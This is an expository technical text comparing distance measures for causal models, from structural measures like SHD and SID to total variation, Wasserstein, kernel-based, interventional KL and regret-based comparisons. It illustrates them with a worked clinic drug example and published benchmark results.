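Interventions on several variables at once remain difficult to handle. Peters and Bühlmann calculate that p variables allow p(2^(p−1) − 1) combinations of an intervention set and an outcome. For 20 variables, that is more than ten million, compared with 380 for single interventions. The combined parents of several treatments may not form a valid adjustment set, even in the true graph. The optimal set is valid whenever any adjustment set is, but adjustment cannot recover every joint effect that is identifiable from the graph. Verifiers for the alternative methods do not yet exist. This lack of verifiers also hinders the development of distances for graphs with hidden variables.

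### Graphs leave out magnitudes

The measures in this section compare arrows, which don't show how large an effect is. In the version of the clinic where doctors prescribe almost regardless of blood pressure, A and H recommend the same treatment and their predictions for recovery differ by less than one percentage point, but the SID is still 4. B scores 0 on every measure in this section, even though it overstates the drug's benefit by 42 percentage points.

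Henckel and colleagues reply that leaving out probabilities is sometimes an advantage. An expert can often say what causes what but not how probable every outcome is in every circumstance. A graph-based distance can still compare that expert's graph with a learned one. Distances that use probabilities, including continuous versions of SID, generally need large samples and are practical only for small graphs. Their results can also depend on the sample size and on how the analyst estimates the distributions.

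The reply works when both parties will consult the same data. Someone who applied B's graph to the clinic's records would adjust for blood pressure and correctly find a recovery rate of 60 per cent with the drug. But a world model also includes predictions about outcomes, and an agent may act on those without consulting any records. A doctor who relied on B's recovery rates would expect 82 per cent of patients to recover.

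## Distances between predicted outcomes of interventions

Graph-based measures cannot detect errors like Model B's wrong recovery rates. To detect them, a measure has to compare the probabilities that two models assign to outcomes after an intervention.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If P and Q are two models' distributions for an outcome O after the intervention do(T=t), and O has finitely many values, then

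TV = ½ Σ |P(o | do(t)) − Q(o | do(t))|, summed over the values o

The factor of 1/2 is there because any extra probability that Q assigns to some values is matched by an equal shortfall on others, and the sum counts both. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

Recovery has only two values, so the TV between two models' predictions is the difference between their predicted recovery rates. With the drug, H predicts 0.60 and A predicts 0.42, a TV of 0.18. Without the drug, they predict 0.50 and 0.68, also a TV of 0.18. B differs from H by 0.22 with the drug and 0.20 without it. By this measure A is slightly closer to H than B is, although A leads a doctor to withhold the drug and B does not. This happens because TV doesn't depend on the direction of an error. A's predicted recovery rate is too low with the drug and too high without it, which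 reverses the choice, whereas B's errors exaggerate the benefit that H predicts.

Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, argued that measures like TV should become the standard for evaluating causal models. In their example, V₃ is the sum of V₁, a tenth of V₂ and random noise. One faulty model omits the arrow from V₁ to V₃, and another omits the arrow from V₂ to V₃. Both have an SHD of 1 and an SID of 1, but their TVs differ. Setting V₁ to 2 shifts the average of V₃ by 2, and the model without the V₁ arrow predicts no shift, which gives a TV of 0.68. Setting V₂ to 2 shifts the average by only 0.2, so the model without the V₂ arrow has a TV of 0.08.

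To score a whole model, Garant and Jensen add up the TVs for all ordered pairs of variables, with the analyst choosing what value to set each variable to. If every intervention in the clinic sets its variable to 1, the total is 0.81 for A and 0.49 for B, so now B is closer to H. Most of A's total comes from two effects that B gets right, the drug's effect on blood pressure and blood pressure's effect on prescribing, which add 0.30 each. Garant and Jensen suggest summing over only the treatments and outcomes of interest when these are clear in advance. For a doctor who cares only about whether the drug helps patients recover, A is then closer to H again.

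### A distance for each level of Pearl's hierarchy

Peyrard and West define three distances, for seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. All three need some distance D between probability distributions, such as TV.

- The *observational distance* (OD) is D between the two models' observational distributions.
- The *interventional distance* (ID) is the average of D over interventions. The evaluator assigns a weight to each variable, and a distribution over the values to which an intervention may set it. By convention, doing nothing counts as one of the interventions.
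- The *counterfactual distance* (CD) is the average of ID over pieces of evidence. For each one, such as "this patient recovered", both models update their noise terms by Bayes' rule before the interventions take place.

After each intervention, ID compares the joint distribution of all the variables, not just one outcome. In the clinic, with D as TV and equal weights, A's distances from H are 0 with no intervention, 0.30 for interventions on the drug, 0.30 for those on blood pressure and 0 for those on recovery, an average of 0.15. B's distances, in the same order, are 0.28, 0.21, 0.28 and 0, an average of 0.19, so A is closer to H. If all the weight goes on interventions on the drug, B is closer.

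| Comparison with H, using TV | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Recovery without the drug | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Sum over ordered pairs, each cause set to 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Observational distance | 0 | 0.28 |
| Interventional distance, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Interventional distance, all weight on the drug | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Every row uses the same models and the same underlying distance. Which model is closer depends on the interventions and outcomes the evaluator includes.

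The counterfactual distance can distinguish models that agree about every intervention, such as the version of H with one noise term for recovery and the version with two independent ones. If all we know is that a patient recovered, the first version gives a 91 per cent chance that the patient would have recovered without the drug, and the second gives 79 per cent.

Peyrard and West prove three theorems about these distances, assuming equal weights, no hidden common causes, and effects that do not cancel out exactly.

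1. With n variables, OD is at most n+1 times ID, and ID is at most n+1 times CD. This holds because OD is one of the n+1 terms that make up the average in ID, and no term is negative. There is no such limit in the other direction, as A shows with an OD of 0 and an ID of 0.15.
2. If ID is 0, the two graphs are identical, so SHD and SID are 0 too. The reverse fails, and B is a counterexample.
3. If OD is 0, then SID is 0 exactly when ID is 0. Without that condition the equivalence breaks down.

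The condition in the third theorem matters because models fitted to finite data almost never have identical observational distributions. Peyrard and West give an example in which SID is a poor guide even though the distributions are nearly identical. Let D be someone's daily intake of a drug and L the improvement in their life expectancy. One model has L := D + noise and the other has L := −D + noise. Both have the graph D → L, so SHD and SID are 0, yet the first model implies that people should take more of the drug and the second that they should take less.

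If people's intake varies little compared with the noise, the records barely distinguish the two models. Suppose intake and noise are both normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 respectively. The TV between the observational distributions is then only about 0.06, but it is 0.68 under an intervention that sets intake to 1.

### Outcomes with magnitudes: Wasserstein distances

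TV does not measure how far apart two outcomes are. If one model predicts a blood pressure of exactly 120 after treatment and another predicts exactly 121, TV is 1, and it would still be 1 if the second model predicted 180. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 in the first case and 60 in the second. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 and 1, it equals TV, so the clinic's figures for recovery stay the same.

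A Wasserstein distance also needs only samples from each distribution, not formulas for their probabilities, which makes it useful for comparing methods of different kinds. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) compares samples from each method's predicted distribution with real samples taken after the intervention, and also reports SID. *PACER* (2026), which introduces a method for learning graphs from large experiments, uses SHD and SID where the true graph is known. For gene data without a known graph, it uses a Wasserstein score and prediction errors on interventions held back from training.

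The Wasserstein score in *CausalBench* (2022), a benchmark of real experiments on single cells, measures the strength of the effects an algorithm finds, not the distance between two models. For each arrow that the algorithm infers between two genes, *CausalBench* measures how much disturbing the first gene changes the distribution of the second. The score is the average over these arrows, and higher is better. An algorithm could score well by reporting only a few strong effects, so *CausalBench* weighs the score against the rate at which the algorithm leaves out real interactions.

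Two observational distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance while the treatment effects calculated from them are far apart. Adjustment compares treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure, and a tiny shift in the readings can change which patients match. Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models*, fix this by restricting how probability may move. Each variable's new value may depend only on its old value, the old and new values of its parents, and fresh randomness. Under suitable assumptions, the difference between two average treatment effects is then at most a constant times the restricted distance, so a bound on the distance also bounds the error in the effect. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the restricted distance does not obey the triangle inequality. It also compares two distributions under a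 single shared graph, so it cannot distinguish H from A, whose observational distributions are identical and therefore at distance 0 whichever graph the analyst uses.

### Does the choice of measure change the conclusions?

Researchers have mostly evaluated causal discovery without considering interventions. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed five years of computer science papers on causal modelling and found 91 that reported an evaluation. Of these, 55 per cent used structural measures such as SHD, and most of that group used nothing else. Only 14 per cent used interventional measures, and 7 per cent used them on data from a real system. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers published between 2019 and 2024. Interventional measures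 appeared in 9 per cent of the studies with simulated data and 7.5 per cent of those with real data. Even where the real data included interventions, 89 per cent of studies did not use them to test predictions. The two surveys selected papers differently, so their percentages don't establish a trend, but interventional measures clearly remained uncommon.

Real data rarely come with known effects, so Garant and Jensen experimented on software, where the same case can run under every treatment. In their database experiment, each case was a query, the treatments were settings such as whether to use an index, and the outcomes included running time. They ran every query under every combination of settings, which revealed the true effects. Then they kept only one run per query, choosing it with probabilities that depended on how many rows the query returned, much as the clinic's doctors prescribe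 according to blood pressure. The remaining data resemble observational records, except that the experimenters know what each intervention would have done. They built similar datasets from Java programs and web requests.

Garant and Jensen used these systems to test how much different mistakes in a graph matter. They started from a graph that gives correct effects and either added arrows from one treatment to every outcome or removed all the arrows leaving one treatment. They repeated this for each treatment and summed the TVs over treatments and outcomes. The table gives the median scores.

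| System | Cases | Change to the graph | SID | SHD | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 473 | Arrows added | 0 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Java | 473 | Arrows removed | 5 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Database | 5,000 | Arrows added | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Database | 5,000 | Arrows removed | 6 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Web requests | 2,599 | Arrows added | 0 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Web requests | 2,599 | Arrows removed | 6 | 3 | 0.25 |

Extra arrows make predictions less accurate, especially for Java, the smallest dataset, but SID does not penalize them. SHD errs in the other direction by penalizing an extra arrow as much as a missing one. For Java, graphs with added arrows even score worse on SHD than graphs with missing arrows, although their predictions have less than half the error.

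The measures also rank algorithms differently. On simulated data from 30 random graphs with 14 variables, GES, a greedy search over equivalence classes, did not beat its two competitors by SHD or SID, but it was consistently the best of the three by TV. When Garant and Jensen made the causal influences weaker, SHD and SID scores got worse because weak influences are harder to detect, while TV scores improved because missing a weak influence causes less error in the predicted outcomes.

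Gentzel and colleagues compared the measures by scoring many graphs that GES had learned from simulated data. SHD and SID were correlated, but SHD was only very weakly correlated with TV, and many graphs scored well on SHD and badly on TV, or the reverse. They also found that simulations are a poor substitute for real systems. They fitted a model to the database records, generated artificial data from it, and ranked three algorithms on those data. The ranking differed from the one on the real records.

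Peyrard and West found the same disagreement using their own distance, ID, which had little correlation with SID among 90 random pairs of causal models. They then ran eight discovery algorithms on simulated systems and on seven published networks, fitting the probabilities in the same way so that only the graphs differed. The algorithms' rankings depended on the measure. On a car insurance network, the algorithm with the worst SID (682) had the best ID.

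These results show that TV and ID rank the algorithms differently from SHD and SID, but not that either ranks them correctly. The argument for preferring TV and ID is that people mostly use causal models to predict the effects of actions, and these distances measure errors in those predictions. But the clinic example shows that two such distances can also disagree with each other when they cover different interventions or outcomes.

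### Kernel-based distances

Two recent measures use kernels to compare interventional distributions without assuming that they have any particular shape. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are, for example close to 1 for nearby numbers and close to 0 for distant ones. Calculating the average similarity between each point and random draws from a distribution gives a curve. With a suitable kernel, different distributions always produce different curves, and the distance between two such curves is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For recovery, the simplest kernel is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise. MMD is then TV times √2, so A's TV of 0.18 becomes an MMD of 0.25.

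Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues (2023), in *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs*, use MMD to make SID reflect how much the predicted effects differ. Their measure takes two graphs and one set of observational records. For each ordered pair of variables, it estimates the effect from those records under each graph, adjusting for the parents of the cause as SID does. It averages the MMD between the two results over the recorded values of the cause, then sums these averages over all pairs. In their example, V₃ = 10V₁ + V₂ + noise. Omitting the weak arrow from V₂ gives a distance of 0.23 and omitting the strong arrow from V₁ gives 0.39, while SHD and SID are 1 in both cases.

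Continuous SID measures how differently two analysts would interpret one dataset, because both graphs draw on the same records. For the drug's effect on recovery, it would compare the 0.60 from H's graph with the 0.42 from A's. But it would still put B at a distance of 0, because it doesn't use B's own recovery rates.

The method also has a shortcut that can hide an error. If both graphs have a path from cause to outcome, and the parents of the cause in *either* graph form a valid adjustment set in the other, it returns 0 without using the records. This is safe if the records fit both graphs, as Dhanakshirur and colleagues assume, but a wrong graph often doesn't fit. For example, graph C is H without the arrow from blood pressure to the drug. Adjusting for blood pressure is valid in C, though unnecessary, so the distance for the drug's effect on recovery is 0. But an analyst who relied on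 C would not adjust, and would get 0.42 instead of 0.60.

*SCMD* (Le Goff and Devijver, 2025) defines a structural causal model distance (SCMD) that takes a separate dataset and a graph for each model. The analyst must already know both graphs. The method estimates each model's interventional distributions from that model's own data and adds up the MMDs over all ordered pairs of variables. Applied to records generated by H, A and B, it would detect both A's reversed arrow and B's wrong recovery rates. One variant counts only effects on a chosen outcome, and another averages over intervention values.

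Le Goff and Devijver test SCMD on two simple comparisons, setting every intervened variable to 1. In the first, both models have the graph X → Y, but Y rises by 3 for each unit of X in one model and by 5 in the other. SID is 0, but SCMD is 0.52. In the second, the two models have opposite arrows and identical observational distributions, like H and A. The MMD between them is 0, but SCMD is 0.89.

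These measures have not settled which algorithms are best either. When Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested algorithms on simulated systems with 20 variables, GES had a lower average SID than the PC algorithm (248 against 268) but a much higher continuous SID (134 against 83). Garant and Jensen had found that GES scored better than PC on TV. The two experiments used different kinds of data and very different sample sizes, 100 observations against 5,000, so both results may be right for their own conditions.

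### What these distances require

If a person can draw the clinic's graph but cannot state the recovery rates, an evaluator would have to estimate those rates from data. The distance would then reflect both differences between the models and errors in the estimated probabilities. Garant and Jensen count this as an advantage when the aim is to evaluate an algorithm, because a poor estimate misleads its user whatever the cause. It is less helpful when the aim is to find out whether two parties hold different beliefs.

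Estimation can also be slow. The running time of SCMD grows with the cube of the number of observations and the cube of the number of variables. With five variables, a laptop took about 7 seconds for 1,000 observations and 12 minutes for 10,000. Large samples do not guarantee accuracy, because the estimate depends on the kernel's width, which sets how near two values must be to count as similar. At the widest setting that Le Goff and Devijver tried, the true SCMD in their first comparison was 0.75, but the estimates from 10,000 observations ranged from 0.55 to 0.60, depending on another technical setting.

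Unlike TV, Wasserstein distances also depend on units. Changing the unit for blood pressure from millimetres of mercury to kilopascals divides its Wasserstein distances by 7.5, though no prediction has changed. If D is a Wasserstein distance, variables with large numbers can dominate ID, so Peyrard and West's software offers to rescale every variable to the same spread. This keeps the choice of units from deciding the result, but it also gives a trivial variable as much influence as survival, unless the evaluator weights the variables by importance.

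The choice of intervention values can matter most. In the life-expectancy example, the two models agree exactly if someone sets intake to 0. Their predictions differ by a TV of 0.08 at 0.1, a typical intake in the records, and by 0.68 at 1. Garant and Jensen let the analyst pick a single value for each variable and doubt that covering more values would be worth the computation, but in this example the distance depends heavily on which value the analyst picks. Peyrard and West average over a distribution that covers every possible value, while continuous SID by default uses the values in the records, which are the ones people already choose.

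SCMD has the same weakness when it uses a fixed value. Its formula puts the models with slopes of 3 and 5 at distance 0 when the intervention sets X to 0, because both lines pass through the origin. This contradicts Le Goff and Devijver's statement that SCMD is 0 only if two models agree about every intervention. In a test on protein measurements from immune cells under nine experimental conditions, they set each variable to its average within each condition. Conditions with different averages therefore received different interventions, so part of the distance between them may reflect that choice instead of a difference in how the cells work.

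Testing extreme values would expose more disagreements, but the records contain few such values. Le Goff and Devijver warn that their estimates may become unreliable outside the range of the data. To learn what two models predict about a drastic action, an evaluator may therefore have to query the models directly or carry out the intervention.

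## Interventional Kullback–Leibler divergence

Total variation distance shows that Model A's predictions for recovery are 0.18 away from H's, but not which of A's assumptions is wrong. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, calculated under interventions, can show this because it splits into one term for each variable's mechanism, the rule that gives the variable's probabilities once its parents are known. An evaluator can also use it to rank models with only samples of what happened after real interventions.

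### Causal KL

O'Donnell and colleagues wanted to score causal discovery algorithms on both wrong probabilities and wrong arrows. Their measure, causal KL, gives every variable an extra parent that represents an experimenter. For the drug X, the new variable X′ has three values: set X to 1, set X to 0, and leave X alone. Causal KL is the ordinary KL divergence between the two enlarged models.

The enlarged versions of H and A are no longer Markov equivalent. In H, the drug now has two unlinked parents, blood pressure and X′, so an experimenter's choice of treatment is independent of blood pressure, whereas in A the choice affects blood pressure.

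O'Donnell and colleagues list five properties that a good score should have:

1. Mistakes about strong influences should cost more than mistakes about weak ones. A stricter version requires the score to be proportional to ordinary KL whenever the two graphs are the same.
2. The score should distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs and prefer the true one.
3. It should be a single number, never negative.
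4. It should be 0 only if both the graph and the probabilities are correct.
5. If the graph is correct, the score should approach 0 as more data improve the estimated probabilities.

The definition doesn't specify how often the experimenter intervenes or with what values, and the three variants of causal KL differ on this. In the first, a separate coin flip for each variable decides whether it is set, and all its values are equally likely. The second uses the same coin flips but draws the values from the reference model, so common combinations come up more often. The third sets every variable except one, again with values from the reference model, and compares the predictions for the remaining variable.

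The choice of values matters in a network where gender and pregnancy both affect a hormone. The first variant sometimes makes a patient both male and pregnant, then penalises a model for its prediction of that patient's hormone level. The second never sets that combination, but it can make a patient pregnant without setting gender, so the patient may be male. The third never produces a pregnant man, and it is the only variant with all five properties. The first two lack the stricter version of the first property, and they can fail the last two properties when some combinations of values are impossible.

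The table shows each variant's score for the clinic, divided by the probability that the experimenter does not intervene on a given variable. O'Donnell and colleagues use the same division, which makes the scores comparable with ordinary KL.

| Divergence from H, in nats | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL | 0 | 0.198 |
| Causal KL, random sets and values | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Causal KL, random sets, values from H | 0.208 | 0.185 |
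| Causal KL, all variables set but one | 0.416 | 0.198 |

B is closer to H under all three variants, which reverses the ranking by ordinary KL. O'Donnell and colleagues found a similar effect in a four-variable network about cancer. Reversing the arrow from metastatic cancer to brain tumour left ordinary KL at 0, but the three variants rose to 0.208, 0.075 and 0.150.

The third variant is equivalent to a sum with one term per variable. For A, blood pressure contributes 0.223, the drug 0.193 and recovery 0. The drug's term reflects A's mistake about how blood pressure affects prescribing, which is irrelevant to a doctor choosing a treatment. Recovery contributes nothing because A gives the right recovery rate once both the drug and the blood pressure are fixed. An experimenter who always fixes both never tests the drug's total effect, part of which passes through blood pressure in A. O'Donnell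 and colleagues concede that the design may seem backwards, since real experiments usually set one variable at a time.

### Comparing a model with data from several environments

Calculating causal KL requires the complete reference model. The measure in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Wildberger, Guo and colleagues, 2023) requires only data from several environments and a list of the variables intervened on in each. It doesn't require the true graph or a description of what each intervention did.

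An intervention here can be any change to a variable's mechanism, so it doesn't require a trial. Suppose H is true, and a second clinic gives the drug to 60 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 40 per cent of the rest, instead of 80 and 20. According to A, the drug determines blood pressure, so 80 per cent of the patients who take it should still have high blood pressure. In the second clinic, only 60 per cent do. A's divergence from H under this intervention is 0.105 nats.

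Let Pᵉ be the distribution in environment e, and Q the compared model's observational distribution. The KL divergence between them splits up as follows, where paᵢ stands for the parents of variable i in the *compared* graph:

KL(Pᵉ, Q) = Σ E[KL(Pᵉ(xᵢ | paᵢ), Q(xᵢ | paᵢ))] + KL(Pᵉ, Pᵉ_G), summed over the variables i

Each term in the sum compares one mechanism with the data and averages over the parents' values in that environment. Interventional KL leaves out the terms for intervened variables and averages the remaining sum over the environments.

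The omitted terms reflect the experimenter's choices rather than the model's errors. Suppose a trial gives everyone the drug, and H predicts the results perfectly. H also describes how doctors normally prescribe, and in H they treat only 20 per cent of patients with normal blood pressure. Including the drug's term would therefore add ½ ln(1/0.2) + ½ ln(1/0.8), or 0.92 nats, to H's divergence, even though H predicted the results correctly.

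The last term in the formula, KL(Pᵉ, Pᵉ_G), penalises a graph for missing arrows. Pᵉ_G is the closest distribution to Pᵉ that satisfies every independence the compared graph implies. For example, graph C is H without the arrow between blood pressure and the drug. C implies that the two are independent, but in the clinic's records they are not, so the term is 0.193 nats whatever probabilities C uses. In a randomised trial they are independent, and the term is zero.

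For A this term is always 0, because a fully connected graph implies no independences. A's mistake appears in the mechanism for blood pressure. When everyone gets the drug, A predicts that 80 per cent of patients will have high blood pressure, but only half do. The separate terms help to locate a mistake. In this trial, A's whole score comes from blood pressure, and B's comes from recovery.

The method depends on a correct list of interventions. If the second clinic also had healthier patients and the evaluator listed only the change in prescribing, the method would penalise H for a difference H was not meant to predict. Wildberger and colleagues also assume that any hidden common causes stay fixed within each environment.

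### When a score of zero means the models are identical

Wildberger and colleagues prove that if two models share a graph, the interventional KL between them is 0 only when they are identical, provided that no variable is intervened on in every environment. This condition means that each mechanism operates undisturbed in at least one environment, where an error in its probabilities can be detected.

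The proof also requires the environments to cover all the relevant values, and interventions that fix a variable may prevent this. Suppose one experiment gives everyone the drug and another gives everyone high blood pressure. No variable is set in both experiments, but neither experiment includes untreated patients with normal blood pressure. A model with H's graph could predict any recovery rate for such patients and still score 0.

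If the true graph is unknown, the environments must also reveal the direction of the arrows. Wildberger and colleagues include the observational records among the environments and give a sufficient condition for each arrow in the compared graph whose direction those records don't determine. An environment meets this condition most simply by intervening on exactly one end of the arrow. It can also intervene on another variable, if a path of arrows leads from that variable to one end and the environment doesn't intervene on the other end. A path to the cause must avoid the effect's other parents, and a path to the effect must avoid the cause's parents.

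An evaluator can check this condition using only the compared graph. For H, the clinic's records and a trial of the drug are enough. The trial intervenes on the drug, which is at one end of two of the arrows. It also covers the third arrow, from blood pressure to recovery, because the drug affects recovery directly and blood pressure has no parents in H that could block the path.

The same data are not enough for A, because a rival model in which the drug affects recovery, and both affect blood pressure, could match A on the records and on every trial of the drug. An evaluator who found that A scored 0 would need another intervention, on blood pressure or recovery, to rule out the rival. For cases where the condition covers only some arrows, Wildberger and colleagues define a score restricted to those arrows. If the observational distributions match, a restricted score of 0 guarantees that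 those arrows point the right way.

### The ranking depends on what the evaluator counts

If the evaluator can make the same interventions in the compared model, interventional KL equals the average KL divergence between the two models' joint predictions for all the variables. This makes the clinic's scores easy to calculate.

| KL divergence from H, in nats | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, do(X=1) | 0.223 | 0.177 |
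| All variables, do(X=0) | 0.223 | 0.119 |
| Recovery only, do(X=1) | 0.065 | 0.132 |
| Recovery only, do(X=0) | 0.069 | 0.087 |
| Interventional KL, both interventions | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| Interventional KL, both interventions and the records | 0.149 | 0.164 |

With the drug, A predicts recovery better than B does, but A's overall score is worse because it is wrong about blood pressure. Leaving variables out can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, and how much it falls depends on how much the error affects the remaining variables. Khanzadeh and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two models differ on a variable that doesn't influence the outcomes of interest under the chosen intervention, so comparing the models on those outcomes doesn't reveal the difference.

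As with total variation distance, A is closer to H than B is when only recovery is counted, even though A leads to the wrong treatment. B is closer when all variables are counted, but only because A is wrong about blood pressure.

The last row shows that the ranking depends on the mix of environments. A matches the records perfectly, so including them lowers its average below B's. Wildberger and colleagues' test for an unknown graph requires the records, so they can't be left out of that test.

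### Outcomes that a model rules out

KL divergence is an average under the reference model, so its value depends on which model is the reference. Suppose the reference model gives a drug a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal reaction, and the compared model gives that reaction probability 0. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite because the ratio of the two probabilities has 0 in the denominator. Wildberger and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

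With the roles reversed, the divergence is about 0.001. When a person's model is the reference, the divergence is therefore infinite if an AI system rules out a danger that the person considers possible, but close to zero if the system assigns a small probability to a danger that the person has ruled out. An evaluator who wants to detect both kinds of disagreement has to calculate the divergence in both directions.

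A tiny nonzero probability is also enough to avoid the infinite penalty. If the compared model gave the reaction a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the divergence would drop from infinity to 0.006 nats, although the model would still understate the risk a thousandfold.

### From KL divergence to total variation distance

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on how far apart two models' probabilities can be:

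TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For recovery with the drug, A's KL divergence of 0.065 gives a limit of 0.181, barely above the actual distance of 0.18. B's divergence of 0.132 gives a limit of 0.257, and the actual distance is 0.22. *On f-Divergences* (2018) credits the proof of this limit to Csiszár and Kullback, and independently, a little later, to Kemperman. The limit is useless for divergences of 2 nats or more, where it is at least 1, because total variation distance can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter above about 1.594 nats and stays below 1 for any finite divergence.

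In general, total variation gives no upper bound on KL. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) points out that total variation can be arbitrarily close to 0 while KL is infinite, as in the example of the fatal reaction. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) derives an upper bound on KL from total variation, but only when the ratio between the two models' probabilities is bounded.

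A low interventional KL also limits how much two models' predictions can differ in most environments. Suppose the average over many environments is 0.01 nats. Because KL is never negative, it can exceed 0.1 nats in at most a tenth of the environments. In the rest, by Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most √(0.1/2), or about 22 percentage points. Wildberger and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, but theirs is looser than this one when the share of exceptions is small.

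Twenty-two points is a wide margin for a score that looks close to perfect, and the guarantee doesn't identify which environments are the exceptions. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) uses a similar average to fit simple models to complicated simulations, and warns that a low average can hide a large discrepancy for a particular intervention. Suppose an evaluator tests A in 99 environments that fix both the drug and the blood pressure, and in one trial that gives everyone the drug. A's average divergence would be only 0.002 nats, although A recommends the wrong treatment for every patient.

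### Likelihood on held-out interventions

In real experiments, evaluators have only a sample of outcomes after an intervention, not the true distribution. They can still rank models by average negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln Q(outcome) over the sample. With enough data, this approaches the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how inherently unpredictable the outcomes are. The entropy is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest score also has the lowest KL divergence.

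In a large trial of the clinic's drug where 60 per cent of patients recovered, H would score 0.673 nats on recovery, A 0.738 and B 0.805. A's score is 0.065 higher than H's and B's is 0.132 higher, and these differences are the KL divergences in the table.

Geneticists use this score because they rarely know the true causal graph. *PACER* tests its graph-learning method on 218,331 melanoma cells in which experimenters disturbed 248 genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The data cover three conditions, including cells grown alone and cells grown with immune cells, and about 960 genes remain in each after filtering. For each condition, the test sets aside all the cells from 20 per cent of the interventions, so a model must predict the effects of disturbing genes that were not disturbed in its training data. Like interventional KL, the method's training score counts only the variables that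 the experimenters did not disturb.

*PACER* had the best likelihood and the lowest average prediction error of the four methods in all three conditions. It took 6 to 11 minutes per dataset, compared with 14 to 17 hours for the method from *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (2022), which introduced this test on the same experiment. The 2022 paper found that several competing methods produced graphs with very few arrows, some with fewer than a hundred, and suggested that this was why they predicted new interventions badly. *SCOUT* (2026) also uses likelihood on unseen interventions to score its method on these data. Its method allows feedback loops and doesn't need to know which genes an experiment targeted.

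These scores show which model predicts best, but not whether any of them predicts well. For a yes-or-no outcome like recovery, an evaluator can estimate the entropy from the trial and subtract it. This is much harder for hundreds of interacting genes, so the model with the best score could still be far from the truth. The scores also use the world as the reference model. If an AI system predicted a trial better than a doctor did, it could get an excellent likelihood precisely because its model differed from the doctor's.

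## Comparing models by the decisions they recommend

Total variation distance (TV) and interventional KL divergence measure how far apart two models' predictions are, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether the models lead to the same choice and, if not, how much worse the wrong choice is. The usual measure of this difference is regret, the value lost by using the other model to decide, as calculated with the reference model.

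### Regret

Calculating regret requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities a model predicts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the action with the highest expected utility according to the compared model.
2. Look up that action's expected utility in the reference model.
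3. Subtract it from the expected utility of the reference model's own best action.

In the clinic example, let recovery have utility 1 and any other outcome 0, so that expected utility is the recovery rate. The reference model, H, predicts a recovery rate of 0.60 with the drug and 0.50 without it. A recommends no drug, so its regret under H is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. B recommends the drug, as H does, so its regret is 0. By TV on recovery, A ranked above B.

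The result depends on the utility function. If it subtracts 0.15 of a recovery for side effects, the expected utility of treatment under H is 0.45, less than the 0.50 without it, so H and A both recommend withholding the drug. B still recommends giving it, which results in a regret of 0.05.

| Cost of treatment | H's choice | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drug | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Drug | 0.05 | 0 |
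| 0.15 | No drug | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | No drug | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | No drug | 0 | 0 |

H stops recommending the drug when the cost reaches 0.10, B stops when it reaches 0.52, and A never recommends it. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, A's average regret is 0.005 and B's is 0.088, so A is the better substitute for H. If the cost is always below 0.10, B is better.

An evaluator who expects people to weigh several goals against each other also has to test the goals in combination, because models that agree on each goal separately can disagree when the goals are combined. H and B both recommend the drug when only recovery counts, and both recommend withholding it when only side effects count. Their recommendations differ when both count and the cost is 0.15.

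### How TV limits regret

A small TV guarantees a small regret for any utility function with values between 0 and 1. Let P and Q be the two models' distributions over outcomes after some action, and let u be the utility function. The difference in expected utility is the sum of u(o) × (P(o) − Q(o)) over all outcomes o. This sum is largest when u is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the TV. The two models' expected utilities for an action therefore can't differ by more than the TV.

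Now let ε be the largest TV over the available actions, a* the best action according to the reference model, and b the best according to the compared model. Write V for the reference model's valuations and W for the compared model's. Then

V(a*) ≤ W(a*) + ε ≤ W(b) + ε ≤ V(b) + 2ε

The outer steps hold because the two valuations of any action differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because the compared model ranks b at least as high as a*. The regret, V(a*) − V(b), is therefore at most 2ε.

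A's TV from H is 0.18, so the limit on its regret is 0.36, and its actual regret is 0.10. B's largest TV is 0.22, so its limit is 0.44, and its actual regret is 0. Regret can also equal the limit. Suppose the reference model predicts recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.40 for two treatments, and the compared model predicts 0.50 for both. The TV is 0.10, so the limit is 0.20, and a doctor relying on the compared model could choose the worse treatment and lose 0.20. Treatment costs don't change the limit if both models agree on them, because they cancel out when we compare the models' valuations of an action.

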